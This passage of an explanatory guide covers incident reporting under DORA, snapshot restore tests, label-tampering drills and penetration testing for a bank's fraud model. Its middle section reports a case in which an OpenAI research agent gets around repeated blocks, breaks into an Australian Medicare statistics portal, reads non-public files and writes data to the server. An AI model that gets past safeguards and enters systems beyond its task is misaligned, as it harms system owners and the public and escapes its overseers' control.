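The firm must also update the intermediate report once it has resumed normal activities. If a deadline falls on a weekend or bank holiday, many firms have until noon on the next working day, but banks get this extension only for the final report.

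If the bank becomes aware of the altered labels at 10:00 on Tuesday and classifies the incident as major at 14:00, it must notify its supervisor by 18:00. If it sends the notification at 17:00, the intermediate report is due by 17:00 on Friday. The bank then has three days to work out when the first bad change was made, since the initial notification doesn't have to include that date.

Despite the 24-hour limit, a firm that takes three days to decide that an incident is major still has four hours from that decision to report it. Silent failures can cause this kind of delay, because staff may spend days wondering whether a dip in recall is real. The bank can decide in advance that a breach of its recall limits requires somebody to classify the incident.

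A firm may have to report the same incident under several EU laws. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* describes a proposal for a single reporting point that would pass such reports on to each authority.

### The Medicare breach

Australia had no comparable deadline for AI developers when an OpenAI agent broke into a government website in June 2026. OpenAI researchers had asked the agent, an internal model, to research public spending on medicine. According to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), the agent got around repeated blocks and reached non-public files in a portal that publishes statistics from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It also wrote data to the server.

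Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) pieced together the next three months from emails and text messages released to parliament:

| Date (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a mailbox meant for tips from the public | 83 |
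| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, which runs the portal, find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of it | 92 |

Richard Marles, the acting prime minister, said that the files held aggregated medical statistics and called the impact "relatively minor" (Xinhua, *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable*, 2026). But for 83 days the agency didn't know that anyone could run commands on its server without an account or password, and an attacker could have found the same weakness.

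Evidence can also be lost when notice comes late. An organisation that deleted its logs after 90 days would have had two days left to save the earliest logs of the breach when staff confirmed the weakness. One that kept snapshots for 30 days, like the bank, would have lost its last pre-breach copy eight weeks before that confirmation.

A legal deadline would have removed only part of the delay. If a 24-hour reporting rule had applied to OpenAI from 12 August, Services Australia could have started work four weeks sooner. But the 54 days before 12 August were lost because OpenAI found the incident only in a retrospective review of billions of agent runs, and a reporting rule can't speed up discovery. The agency also lost time because its staff checked the mailbox once a day, and the email went unread for almost 36 hours.

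A government review, PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, called the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also found that the government's incident procedures, which were designed and tested for malicious attacks, didn't suit this new kind of incident. The review recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting with time limits. By November the government planned to go further by making reports compulsory and creating a new regulator, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026).

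The bank can apply this without waiting for a law. Its contracts can require suppliers to phone a named duty officer within 24 hours of discovering an incident, and it can occasionally send a fake warning to its own public mailbox to measure how long staff take to pick it up. It should also rehearse an incident that involves no attacker, such as the app that began sending euros instead of cents.

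### Restore tests

A snapshot that nobody has restored may be incomplete, or unreadable because the only person with the decryption key has left. Once a month, the bank picks a snapshot at random and has the engineers on duty restore it to an isolated set of machines. They check the snapshot's hashes and signatures, load the model, and send it the fixed test payments. Its scores should exactly match those on record.

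Twice a year they also retrain the model from the restored labels. If the bank fixes every random choice and the order of operations, the new file should have the same hash as the old one. A different hash suggests that the snapshot lacks something that affected the original training, such as a setting or a package.

Staff record how long the whole exercise takes, because the plan only works if recovery is fast enough. The bank can rely on the fixed rules alone for eight hours before it exceeds its impact tolerance, but training takes ten, so retraining cannot be the first repair. Staff need a clean earlier model that they can load in minutes, and a test is the best way to find out whether they have one.

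### Harmless marked records

The bank can measure how quickly it notices tampering by running a test on its own data. An internal auditor invents 20 payments, adds them to the label store, and later uses an ordinary analyst's account at an odd hour to change their labels from "fraud" to "genuine". The auditor then times how long it takes someone to raise the alarm.

The auditors' test records must do no harm if nobody notices them. Before every run, the training job removes these records by payment number, using a list that the auditors keep outside the label store. The job should remove a listed payment only if the auditors created it. Otherwise, an attacker with access to the list could add real frauds to it, and the job would remove them from the training data.

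A good record in such drills proves less than it seems to. Suppose the bank runs 30 and detects every one. If the true chance of missing a drill is *p*, the chance of a perfect record is (1 − *p*)<sup>30</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/30</sup> ≈ 0.095

so at 95% confidence the bank could still be missing about one in ten. To get the limit down to 5% it needs 59 drills without a miss, and for 1% about 300. At one a month, 300 drills would take 25 years.

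The bank could automate the drills and run one every day, but the auditor should vary the account, the hour, the size of the change and the route. Repeating the same drill 300 times would mostly test the same alarm, and would not show whether the bank could detect a thief who edits the model file instead.

### Threat-led penetration tests

DORA requires the firms that supervisors select, generally the larger ones, to undergo a threat-led penetration test at least every three years. Testers study which attackers are likely to target the firm, then imitate their methods on its live systems for at least 12 weeks. Only a few people at the firm know about the test. Afterwards, the testers and the defenders review the attack together.

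Defenders have missed intruders in similar tests. In 2022, testers from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, broke into a large infrastructure organisation that had asked for the test. They moved between its sites and came close to its most sensitive systems, one of which they couldn't enter because it required a second login factor. CISA considered the organisation's security mature, yet the organisation's staff detected nothing, even when the testers tried to provoke a response. In another CISA test, at a federal agency in 2023, the testers went unnoticed for about five months. CISA publishes such cases because other organisations can learn from them, so these cases don't show how often defenders fail.

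A standard test might end when the testers gain an administrator's password or reach the payment system. The bank should also ask the testers to change a fraud label and get the change past Saturday's signed list unnoticed. They can use the auditors' marked records for this, so that a successful attack doesn't weaken the model protecting customers that week.
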